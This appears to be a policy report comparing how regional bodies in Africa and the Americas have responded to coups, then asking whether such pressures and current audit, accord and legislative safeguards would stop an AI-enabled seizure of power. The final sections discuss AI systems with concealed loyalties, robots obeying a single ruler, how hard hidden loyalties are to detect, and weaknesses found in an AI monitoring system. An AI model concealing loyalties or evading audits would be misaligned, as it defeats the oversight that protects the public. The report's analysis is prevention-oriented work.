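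A worldwide comparison gets around part of this problem, because some regions have no such rules. In the doctoral dissertation *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat*, Wobig (2013) studied the democracy clauses of eight regional organisations, counting only treaty clauses that included suspension as a possible penalty. According to *Coup D' tat Prevention* (2017), an online copy of the dissertation's opening chapter, countries under such clauses were less likely to experience a coup attempt between 1991 and 2008, and the attempts that did occur were less likely to succeed. The lower success rate makes sense if officers outside the plot wait to see which side will win, since they have less reason to join a coup that neighbours will refuse to recognise.

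Countries don't join these organisations at random, however. The clauses require members to be democracies, and established democracies have fewer coups anyway, which would make the clauses look more effective than they are. But governments that fear their own armies have the most reason to sign, which would bias the comparison the other way. Wobig described the evidence as promising but not decisive, and noted that it varied widely between cases.

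His case studies of Honduras, Mali and Thailand suggest that coup leaders consider the treaties when choosing allies and deciding how to justify themselves. In Honduras, for example, Micheletti insisted that he had come to power through "an absolutely legal transition". This resembles the displacement of election fraud, since coup leaders responded to a rule against open seizures of power partly by making theirs look legal.

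### The return of coups

By 2017 many observers thought coups in Africa were dying out. Schiel and Powell (2017) noted in *Silent Guns* that the continent had gone two years without an attempt, after more than 200, over 100 of them successful. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, calls this the longest such gap since decolonisation. The gap was weaker evidence of a decline than it seemed, because if successful coups happen at random at a rate of 0.8 a year, any given three-year period has about a 9% chance of containing none.

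The return of coups is harder to explain by chance. Dersso and Shewadeg count eleven coups in nine African states between 2020 and December 2025, or 1.8 a year. At the old rate of 0.8 a year, the chance of eleven or more in six years would be about 1%, although coups may cluster, which would make such a run more likely. The rate is now slightly higher than in the 1990s, before the rules existed, even though the written rules had, if anything, become stricter since 2000. So the rules either mattered less than the earlier studies implied or mattered only while officers expected governments to enforce them.

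The table includes Sudan's 2019 coup and the failed attempt in Benin as well as the eleven. The outcomes are as of June 2026.

| Country and date | Regional response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, April 2019 | African Union suspension in June | Soldiers agreed to share power with civilians; suspension lifted |
| Mali, August 2020 and May 2021 | African Union and ECOWAS suspensions; ECOWAS embargo in 2022 | No election; left ECOWAS |
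| Chad, April 2021 | No suspension | Coup leader won the 2024 election |
| Guinea, September 2021 | African Union and ECOWAS suspensions | Coup leader won the December 2025 election; African Union suspension lifted |
| Sudan, October 2021 | African Union suspension | Civil war since 2023; still suspended |
| Burkina Faso, January and September 2022 | African Union and ECOWAS suspensions | No election; left ECOWAS |
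| Niger, July 2023 | African Union suspension; ECOWAS embargo and threat of force | No election; left ECOWAS |
| Gabon, August 2023 | African Union and Central African suspensions | Coup leader won the April 2025 election; African Union suspension lifted |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | African Union suspension; the southern African bloc did not suspend | Coup leader in power |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | African Union and ECOWAS suspensions | Military rule |
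| Benin, December 2025 (failed) | Nigerian air strikes and ECOWAS troops | President stayed in office |

None of the eleven coups has led to a handover to an elected civilian. Sudan came closest to a reversal when the generals reinstated the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, in November 2021, but he resigned six weeks later.

### When have soldiers given power back?

Regional pressure reversed some earlier seizures of power. In July 2003, soldiers in São Tomé and Príncipe overthrew the president while he was in Nigeria. He resumed office a week later after regional mediation. In Togo, the army installed Faure Gnassingbé as president in February 2005 after his father died in office. ECOWAS and the African Union imposed sanctions, and he stepped down within three weeks. He won a violent and disputed election that April and has run the country since.

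The Institute for Security Studies' *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?* (2026) lists four cases in which outsiders effectively combined talks with a military threat: Niger in 2010, Mali in 2012, Burkina Faso in 2015 and The Gambia in 2017.

The Gambia is the clearest case. Yahya Jammeh had ruled for 22 years when he lost the December 2016 election and refused to leave. ECOWAS massed troops on the border, Senegalese soldiers crossed it, and Jammeh went into exile. The Gambia has a tiny army and Senegal almost surrounds it, so this case is weak evidence of what ECOWAS could do to a large state. In Burkina Faso, the presidential guard seized the transitional leaders in September 2015, and the regular army marched on the capital to free them. Regional pressure probably helped, but the guard gave up within a week largely because the rest of the army opposed it.

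Madagascar shows that the ban on coup leaders running in post-coup elections can work. Andry Rajoelina took power there with army support in 2009. The southern African bloc pressed both him and the president he had ousted to stay out of the 2013 election that ended the transition, and someone else won. Rajoelina won the presidency in 2018, so the ban delayed him by five years.

### Mali and Niger

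ECOWAS used its strongest economic penalties against Mali. In January 2022, after the junta proposed to stay in power for several more years, the bloc closed borders, stopped most trade and froze the government's assets at the common central bank. Mali missed debt payments. In July ECOWAS lifted the sanctions because the junta had promised to hold a presidential election in February 2024. This gave up the bloc's leverage in return for a promise, as the EU did when it released money to Hungary, and the junta later postponed the election indefinitely.

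The Institute for Security Studies argues that the embargo hurt ordinary people and turned them against ECOWAS, which helped the officers present themselves as defenders of the nation. Meanwhile, some neighbouring countries increased their cooperation with Mali's rulers.

In Niger, the head of the presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tiani, detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. ECOWAS imposed an embargo and gave the officers a week to restore Bazoum or face possible military action, and Nigeria cut off electricity to Niger. The African Union's Peace and Security Council had separately given them fifteen days. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on them. ECOWAS let its deadline pass and then ordered its standby force to prepare, but no troops went in. The Council suspended Niger in August but did not support the plan to use force.

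The threat was hard to believe because Nigeria would have had to provide most of the soldiers, and its senate opposed an invasion. The officers were also holding Bazoum, so an invasion to restore him could have killed him. An unfulfilled threat may be worse than none, because it leads future plotters to expect later threats to be empty too.

In January 2024 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced they were leaving ECOWAS. The bloc lifted most of its sanctions on Niger a month later, partly to persuade them to stay, but they formally left in January 2025. In March 2025 Niger's coup leader, Tiani, took the oath as president for a five-year transition. Suspension had little force against these three governments because nobody in their own Alliance of Sahel States would punish them for a coup.

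### Why did the Benin coup fail?

On 7 December 2025 soldiers announced on Benin's state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but they hadn't captured him. His government asked Nigeria for help, Nigerian jets struck the rebels' positions the same day, and ECOWAS sent in troops from its standby force. France provided surveillance and logistical support. The attempt had failed by the evening.

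Benin differed from Niger in the ways that matter most for a military response. The president was free to ask for help, most of the army was loyal, and the intervention took hours instead of weeks. ECOWAS also had a recent failure to make up for. The case is good evidence that fast outside force can help defeat a coup that is already struggling. It is weaker evidence of deterrence, since the soldiers knew the rules and attempted the coup anyway, perhaps because of what had happened in Niger.

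### Elections that end a suspension

The African Union has been more lenient with officers who held elections. When Chad's president, Idriss Déby, died in April 2021, the army suspended the constitution and put his son Mahamat in charge. The Peace and Security Council didn't suspend Chad, largely because it was an important partner against armed groups in the region. The council declared that junta members could not stand for election, but took no action when Mahamat Déby stood in 2024 and won.

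The Council suspended Gabon within a day of its coup in August 2023. The coup's leader, General Brice Oligui Nguema, won the presidential election of April 2025 with about 90% of the vote, and the Council lifted the suspension that month. Guinea's coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, held a referendum in September 2025 on a constitution that allowed him to run, won the presidency in December and took office on 17 January 2026. Five days later the Council congratulated him and readmitted Guinea, according to *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown*, a June 2026 article by the constitutional lawyers Saeed and Weldemariam. The African Union had set a precedent in 2014, when it readmitted Egypt after its coup leader, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, won the presidency.

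Dersso and Shewadeg argue that this leniency has made coups worthwhile again. An invented example shows how it could. Suppose an officer values staying in power for good at 100, a short transition followed by retirement at 30, and prison after a failed coup at −60. About half of Africa's coup attempts succeed, so if he is certain that the ban will keep him out of the election, a coup is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 60 = −15, and he doesn't attempt one. If he is certain that it won't, a coup is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, and he does. He attempts a coup if he thinks the chance of enforcement is below about 57%. After Chad, Gabon and Guinea, a reasonable officer would put that chance far lower.

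The argument is plausible but probably explains only part of the wave. Mali, Guinea, Sudan and Burkina Faso had coups before Gabon's election, and Mali's first coup came before Chad's. The ban also does little to deter an officer who doesn't intend to hold an election, such as Assimi Goïta, who led both coups in Mali. In the Sahel, jihadist violence and the example of successful coups in neighboring countries may have mattered more than the Council's decisions.

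### What counts as a coup?

The rules can be hard to apply to a single event, as in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. In October 2025, after weeks of youth-led protests, an elite army unit in Madagascar sided with the crowds and Rajoelina, by then president, fled. The constitutional court declared the presidency vacant and handed it to the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina. Many protesters welcomed him. The African Union suspended the country, but the Southern African Development Community, the regional bloc, did not.

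Saeed and Weldemariam take this as a sign that the distinction between constitutional and unconstitutional change has broken down. That seems too pessimistic about this case. An armed unit decided who would be president and the court then approved it, so the African Union was right to consider the order of events and not just the court's approval. If a court's approval were enough, coup leaders could get around the rules by finding a court to approve their takeover.

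In Guinea-Bissau, soldiers seized power in November 2025, just before the authorities were due to announce the results of a presidential election. Dersso and Shewadeg describe the coup as the work of the incumbent, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, who wanted to avoid defeat. If they are right, the ordinary response of suspending the country until the soldiers hold a new vote misses the main offender and gives him what he wanted, because it leaves the old result unannounced. The African Union and ECOWAS suspended Guinea-Bissau, and in January 2026 the junta set new elections for that December.

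### Presidents who rewrite constitutions

The most common complaint about the rules is that they are enforced against soldiers who stage coups but not against presidents who entrench themselves. The African Charter covers at least some entrenchment, meaning steps by those in power to make their own removal very hard or impossible. But the Institute for Security Studies counts seven African Union suspensions for coups between June 2019 and August 2023, while the Union stayed silent over constitutional changes that the institute says extended presidents' time in office in five countries: Côte d'Ivoire (2016), Guinea (2020), Gabon, Rwanda and the Central African Republic (all 2023). Rwanda's inclusion is arguable, since a 2015 referendum had already removed the main obstacle to Paul Kagame's staying on, but the contrast would remain without it.

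ECOWAS has done slightly better than the African Union at responding to presidents who extend their own rule. It suspended Niger in October 2009, when President Mamadou Tandja stayed on past his term, whereas the African Union waited until soldiers removed him four months later. But in 2015 ECOWAS leaders dropped a proposal to limit every president in the region to two terms, after Togo and The Gambia objected. In 2024 Togo adopted a constitution that moved executive power to a new post without term limits. Faure Gnassingbé, the president at the time, now holds that post, and ECOWAS imposed no sanctions. When ECOWAS troops defended Benin's government in 2025, the main opposition party had already lost its place in the coming presidential election under endorsement rules that President Patrice Talon's allies had passed.

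The Americas have the same gap. The Inter-American Democratic Charter also covers serious alterations of the constitutional order, but in 2018 only 19 OAS members voted for a resolution that opened the way to suspending Venezuela, and suspension required 24 votes.

Some of the governments making these decisions have extended their own leaders' terms. The cases are also legally difficult, because an amendment passed by parliament or referendum is lawful on its face, and countries have good reasons to change their constitutions. A narrower rule would be easier to apply. If members agreed that no change to term limits could benefit the president in office, the Council would only have to check who was in office when the change passed.

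A rule against presidents entrenching themselves might have prevented Guinea's 2021 coup. President Alpha Condé had used a 2020 referendum to reset his term count, many people died in the unrest, and some Guineans welcomed the coup as a correction. In Gabon, soldiers began their coup minutes after the authorities announced a third term for Ali Bongo. But in Niger, Mohamed Bazoum's own guard overthrew him only two years after he took office in the country's first transfer of power between elected presidents. Tolerating entrenchment gives officers a good excuse for a coup, but some will attempt one without that excuse.

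### Suspension as a bargaining tool

Defenders of the African Union's practice see suspension as a bargaining tool. Juntas want a seat at summits and the recognition that comes with it, so the Union can offer readmission in return for an election and a constitution. On this view, insisting on Article 25(4) in Gabon would probably not have removed Nguema. He was widely popular and had the army's support, and he might have kept ruling without an election, as Goïta has in Mali. Gabon now at least has a constitution with term limits, while Mali has had no election and its rulers have not kept to a timetable for one.

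In April 2023 the Council also began informal meetings in Addis Ababa with the governments it had suspended, and it held the eighteenth round in February 2026. According to the Institute for Security Studies, diplomats on both sides found the meetings useful for airing problems and agreeing on timetables. But Mali and Burkina Faso postponed elections they had promised, and some juntas refused to let African Union officials visit. The institute concludes that talks need to be backed by coercion, including a credible collective threat of force. In 2023 it had recommended narrower sanctions that spare ordinary citizens. The two recommendations are compatible, but member states haven't agreed on either.

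Suspension can also get in the way of bargaining. After Sudan's generals seized full power in 2021 and went to war with each other in 2023, the African Union needed to deal with men it had excluded and, according to Saeed and Weldemariam, resorted to indirect contacts. They propose judging each transition on inclusion, civilian control and guarantees against military entrenchment, as well as on whether an election has been held. This would have made it harder for Guinea to return after a vote on terms that its coup leader had set. But a longer list of criteria also gives governments more room to excuse their allies, which makes penalties harder for officers to predict and so weakens deterrence.

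The case for bargaining with coup leaders is strongest when only one country is considered. Once Nguema was in power, an election that he won may well have been the best outcome available to Gabon. The harm falls on other countries, where officers learn from each such bargain that a coup can end in a recognised presidency. The Council could reduce that harm by making deals less attractive to coup leaders, for example by readmitting a country only after its coup leader has served a single short term. It would have to announce this rule before the next coup. After Guinea's return, six countries were still waiting for readmission: Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Mali, Niger and Sudan.

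## Would the same pressures work against an AI-enabled seizure of power?

Some of the same pressures would work, mainly in poor countries and for as long as people do most of a state's work. But most of the outside pressures described in earlier sections worked through people the ruler needed, such as soldiers who might change sides. In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a small group takes control of a state or a comparable institution by using advanced AI in place of human supporters. Nobody has done this yet, so the only evidence comes from seizures of power without AI.

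### The threat

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. This was far beyond the AI that existed when they wrote in April 2025. They also use "coup" more broadly than this report does, to include presidents who dismantle the checks on their own power and company heads who take over a state.

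They argue that even dictators have needed other people's cooperation, and that AI could remove that need. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys only him, even without planning a coup at the time. For example, during a confrontation with a rival power, a president might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the army might deploy them quickly for fear of falling behind. If nobody had decided what the robots should do when his orders conflict with the law, they might later carry out illegal ones.

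An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army or ministry that uses it while really serving someone else, most likely the head of the company that built it. Researchers have trained models that conceal a simple goal, but Davidson and his co-authors thought in 2025 that it would be very hard to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. They expect this to become easier if AI takes over AI development, because fewer people would be watching.

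Even without loyal machines in the army, a few people could gain an advantage by having far better AI than everyone else. They might use it for political strategy, propaganda or cyberattacks. Opponents with equally good AI could resist, so the danger depends on exclusive access. Davidson and his co-authors expect access to narrow because fewer organisations will be able to afford to build the best systems and governments may restrict the most dangerous ones to a handful of people.

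### Why coups need other people

*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review by a political scientist, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. Officers don't want to fight their own army or end up on the losing side. He rejects the ideas that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Most of those he interviewed said their politics had little to do with whom they supported, according to a review in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs.

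Suppose, for example, that an officer loses 10 if he joins a coup that fails, because he goes to prison, and 4 if he resists a coup that succeeds, because he loses his job. If he thinks the coup has a chance p of succeeding, he expects to lose 4p by resisting and 10(1 − p) by joining, so he joins if p is above 10/14, or about 71%. His opinion of the government doesn't appear in the calculation, because one officer's choice rarely decides the outcome. An army that dislikes the plotters may still join them if each officer expects the others to.

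Plotters therefore try to raise p. They seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they tell a meeting of senior officers that everyone present has agreed and wait to see whether anyone objects. In July 2016, Turkish officers took over the state broadcaster but left private channels on the air, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used one of them to call his supporters onto the streets. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* that plotters have to control the main stations and shut down the others.

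Outsiders can lower p. Nigeria's air strikes probably did so in Benin in 2025, and the prospect of isolation might too, if officers doubt that a government without allies abroad would last.

A robot that simply follows instructions makes no such calculation. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson said that plotters might need only 10% of an army's AI systems to be loyal to them if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Any remaining human officers would then see a force already moving and raise their own estimates of p.

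### Which pressures depend on people?

Kenya and Malawi gave in to donor pressure in the early 1990s partly because they needed foreign money. Davidson and his co-authors compare AI to oil, which lets a government fund itself without taxing its citizens and so makes it less accountable to them. AI would also make the government less dependent on donors. But a poor state would probably have to buy advanced AI from abroad, which would give foreign suppliers some leverage, since they could refuse to sell it or limit what it will do for a government. Davidson thinks refusing would only delay autocracies' access to AI, because China would eventually sell them its own. Donors have the same problem when another patron replaces their aid.

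A new ruler wants recognition partly because it helps him borrow money and partly because it helps persuade his own officials to obey. AI officials that obeyed only him would remove the second reason. AI officials that followed the law instead would need a way to identify the lawful ruler, and a court's ruling might settle it. Plotters would then have an even stronger reason to pressure judges.

The power to refuse orders is the condition most at risk. In the eight disputed post-Soviet and Serbian elections compared earlier, the ruler fell only where the security forces stood aside, split or gave way. Davidson points out that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, which makes it very hard for a president to use them in a coup. If robots replaced these soldiers, that loyalty would depend on how someone had programmed the robots. The same would be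 true if AI replaced civil servants, including electoral commission staff, who can now delay an order, refuse it or tell a journalist.

Strikes also work because rulers need workers. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that gave up power after much of society stopped cooperating. He may have in mind the late 1970s, when doctors, lawyers and other professionals went on strike, and the soldiers handed over to an elected government in 1979. Zunes (2016) criticizes most research on coups for ignoring this kind of civil resistance. Singh's account gives civilians a small role during the coup itself, but they matter more afterwards, when the new rulers have to run the country.

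*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that strikers would have nothing to withhold in a fully automated economy. Partial automation would leave them some leverage. The miners who went on strike against Milošević supplied coal for Serbia's electricity, and data centres need electricity too. A ruler who depended on AI would therefore remain vulnerable to strikes by power station workers, at least until he could replace them.

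Time matters as well. In Benin the intervention took hours, whereas in Niger the officers had weeks to consolidate power while their neighbours debated. AI might help a small group act before anyone noticed, because the group would need fewer accomplices who could reveal the plan. But a president who gradually put loyal AI into ministries would be acting in public, perhaps over years. Outsiders would have plenty of time but no obvious moment to step in, which is also why they have struggled with democratic backsliding.

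Many past successes came late. The term limit that Kenya adopted in the early 1990s had no effect on Daniel arap Moi until 2002. Over time, rulers grow old, run out of money, quarrel with their allies or lose elections they expected to win. 80,000 Hours argues that an AI-run government could pursue a dictator's aims after his death, and that a regime with no foreign rivals would face no outside threat. Both ideas are speculative, but if they are right, a policy that takes ten years to work would be much less useful against an AI-enabled seizure of power than it was in Kenya.

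### Poor states, great powers and AI companies

How much pressure would remain depends on where the seizure happens. The table gives rough judgements for a period when AI has replaced some but not all soldiers and officials.

| Source of pressure | Aid-dependent state | Great power | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside money | Strong, unless another patron pays | Very weak | Strong at first, through customers and investors |
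| Recognition | Moderate | Very weak | Strong while it needs courts and contracts |
| People who can refuse | Strong until robots replace soldiers | Weakens as the army automates | Weak inside the company, stronger outside |
| Strikes | Strong | Moderate | Weak if AI does the company's work |
| Time to respond | Hours to weeks | Possibly years, without a clear trigger | Long if someone detects the plan, otherwise very short |
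| Later reversal | Likely | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The existing tools are best suited to aid-dependent states. Ordinary coups are also most likely to continue in these states, since Singh found that armies that have staged a successful coup are more likely to attempt another, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. These armies will probably be among the last to replace their soldiers with robots.

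A great power doesn't depend on aid that donors could suspend, and few governments would refuse to recognise its ruler. Davidson thinks China and Russia are especially exposed, because their leaders have already removed most of the checks that a president elsewhere would have to overcome. He sometimes feels "a bit hopeless" about preventing a seizure of power there, and his best suggestion is that other powerful people in those countries act early. In the United States, the courts, Congress, the army and the states would have to do what donors and neighbours did in Malawi or The Gambia. The stakes would also be higher. *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the Forethought report, suggests that someone who wanted to control the world might do best to seize the leading AI country first.

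Companies have little history of seizing states. Davidson's main precedent is the "banana republics", where American fruit companies interfered in much poorer countries. He knows of no weapons manufacturer that has attempted a coup with its own products. He says this is because soldiers have to operate the weapons and several firms supply them. Autonomous weapons designed by a single dominant AI company would remove both obstacles.

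Such a company's AI would still have to pass an army's security checks and keep its loyalty secret across hundreds of different systems, and someone might discover the loyalty years later with a better test. Filan also suggests that an executive who learned that AI can hide its loyalties should worry that it was hiding some from him. Davidson thinks a company might have good enough tests to settle that worry, but he agrees that it would make cautious executives hesitate.

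### Is prevention easier than it was with coups?

An AI-enabled seizure of power is in some ways easier to watch for than a traditional coup. Donors tried to influence politics in more than a hundred countries, but few organisations can build the most advanced AI. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. A government can watch a few companies far more closely than donors could watch a hundred armies. But the small number of companies is also part of what makes exclusive access to the most advanced AI possible.

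Prevention can also start before anyone tries to seize power. Most anti-coup tools take effect after the event, and officers can plan a coup in a few private conversations. Military AI has to be developed, tested and bought, and each stage gives outsiders something to inspect. Davidson and his co-authors add that many leaders might consider seizing power only if they had an easy opportunity, so removing it could prevent most attempts even if a determined leader could get around the obstacles.

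Almost everyone would lose from an AI-enabled seizure of power, including most people who are powerful now, so reformers have many potential allies. But this shared interest may not be enough. In Singh's theory, officers who would all be better off without a coup may still go along with one if they don't know that others will resist. 80,000 Hours worries that secrecy, rapid change and biased AI advisers could make it harder to know whether others will resist.

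Coups are also rare. *Coups and regimes*, a set of course notes based on Powell and Thyne's data, counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, or about 4%, and very few of them were in mature democracies. This is good evidence about countries with human soldiers but much weaker evidence about automated armies, because mature democracies are usually thought to be stable because their soldiers are loyal to their institutions and trust each other to be loyal too. Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but he called that number "very made up", and nobody has a better basis for a precise figure.

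### Will AI have these effects at all?

The argument depends on AI becoming both extremely capable and widely used in government and armies, and critics doubt both. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but put that date at 2116 when asked about automating every occupation. Forecasts that change by 69 years with the wording are a poor basis for planning. Companies could also progress too evenly for one to pull far ahead, which would make exclusive access matter much less.

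Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, because organisations change slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, officials who can refuse orders will remain in place for a long time. But their analysis excludes military AI, and competition between armies is the main reason Davidson and his co-authors expect hasty adoption.

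Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI outperformed debate champions, which weakens 80,000 Hours' suggestion that there may be a low ceiling on how persuasive AI can become. That doesn't mean AI could talk an army into a coup, since officers choose sides mostly by who they think will win.

Institutions might also adapt, since legislators, judges, journalists and voters would try hard to keep their power if they could see what was happening. If people don't trust AI to follow its users' intentions, armies will be slower to deploy it and a would-be ruler will be more reluctant to rely on it for a coup. That protection would disappear if AI became reliably obedient, or if a ruler wrongly believed that it had.

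## What does the record imply about the safeguards now proposed?

The record suggests that audits and disclosure rules could make an AI-enabled seizure of power less likely, mainly where someone independent can punish the wrongdoing they reveal. In the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, few existing safeguards have that backing.

80,000 Hours lists ten proposals, and most of them fall into six groups:

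- audits that test models for hidden loyalties
- published rules on what AI may do, and training that makes models follow the law
- access to the best systems for several bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors
- contracts between governments and developers that stop any one party from gaining too much influence
- duties to disclose what AI systems can do and how people are using them
- protection for whistleblowers

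### What exists, and who can enforce it?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee it all. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and hacking by the models, and says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

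The accord is currently not legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). It sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply with audits of very different quality (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

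Illinois has gone further with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law's strictest requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. From 2028, these companies must hire independent auditors every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law in the civil courts.

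New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach highly subjective judgements. The objection has some merit, because an auditor can more easily check whether a company followed its framework than whether the framework is good.

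Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. In June 2026 two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft that would have required audits every six months by licensed auditors, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing their own audit rules. In November one of them published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections earlier that month, and it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and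 colleagues, 2026).

| Safeguard | Status in early December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies signed; auditors due by 31 December | Nobody |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Work under way or agreed | No public authority; evaluators can protest in public |
| Illinois law | False-statement ban from 2027; audits and whistleblower rules from 2028 | Illinois attorney general |
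| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Nobody unless it passes |

### Audits and election observers

An audit for hidden loyalties resembles an election observation mission, because the host lets outsiders look for misconduct that it may want to hide. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

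Observers reduced fraud at the polling stations they watched, but parties in Ghana moved some of it elsewhere. OpenAI's evaluators each watch only a small area. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and Transluce can't tell the public about results from models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An insider could build a loyal model outside these areas. In Afghanistan, the threat of photographs seems to have deterred officials at nearby polling centres too, because they had no list of the centres researchers would visit. Evaluators would probably deter more if they could also choose, without notice, which models and training runs to examine.

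Observers' verdicts also depended on who sent them. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators, much as governments decide which observers to invite. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties. METR says in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models. A company that wants public trust has a reason to choose an evaluator like METR, but the accord doesn't stop it from choosing a friendlier one.

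Evaluators can find real faults. In October 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, published the results of three weeks spent attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to METR's *Updates* page, they discovered several new vulnerabilities. But no outside authority can make OpenAI fix them, just as none could make Turkey act on observers' criticisms of its 2017 referendum.

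A clean audit of an AI model is weaker evidence than a clean report from election observers, because observers know what a broken seal looks like, whereas nobody has a reliable test for a well-hidden loyalty. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure evaluators learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test settings.

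The current audits also look mainly for models that work against their developer's intentions. Apollo, for example, will test whether OpenAI's models could do so secretly. But a model secretly loyal to a developer's chief executive might be doing exactly what the most powerful person at the company intended. To catch that, evaluators would have to find out who shaped the model's training and why, which means reading internal records and questioning staff. 80,000 Hours is right that the two kinds of audit overlap, since both look for tampering with a model's goals, but evaluators will struggle to detect secret loyalty if the chief executive can keep them from seeing the relevant records.

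In other respects evaluators have an advantage over election observers. They can stay for months instead of a day, and they have only a few companies to cover. Every copy of a model is also identical, so they need to find a hidden loyalty only once. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Bank inspectors are a closer match than election observers, except that they work for an authority with legal powers over the bank.

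### Pledges, published rules and contracts

The nearest precedents for the companies' voluntary pledges are conditions that nobody enforced. ECOWAS lifted its sanctions on Mali in return for a promise of elections, which the junta then postponed indefinitely. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators the same access as an employee. In thezvi's view, the November agreements fall well short of that promise. They are short pilots without access to the staff's internal messages, and none includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. That may well be true, since the accord requires less than Altman promised.

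But the agreements could grow into something stronger. OpenAI calls them a first phase, and Anthropic at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish but later became more open in its talks with them, according to Reuters. Companies that compete for customers and staff may care more about a reputation for keeping promises than Mali's officers did. The November agreements are too recent to show whether the companies do.

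Published rules on what an AI system may do resemble the African Union's anti-coup rules, which set out the consequences of a coup in advance but lost force as governments made exceptions. Developers can also train a model to refuse illegal orders, and that rule, unlike the African Union's, would work without a vote by governments. This training would help most against an official who uses AI that he did not build and can't change, and least against someone with the authority to retrain or replace the model. 80,000 Hours warns that people in power might remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

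Of the proposed safeguards, contracts are the most like political conditionality. A developer could supply a ministry or army on condition that nobody uses its AI against courts, voters or the legislature, and withdraw the service if anyone does. Conditions on aid worked when the ruler needed the money, believed the threat and had no other patron. A government that can buy similar AI from a rival company is in the same position as a ruler with another patron, so one developer's conditions achieve little unless other developers insist on the same terms.

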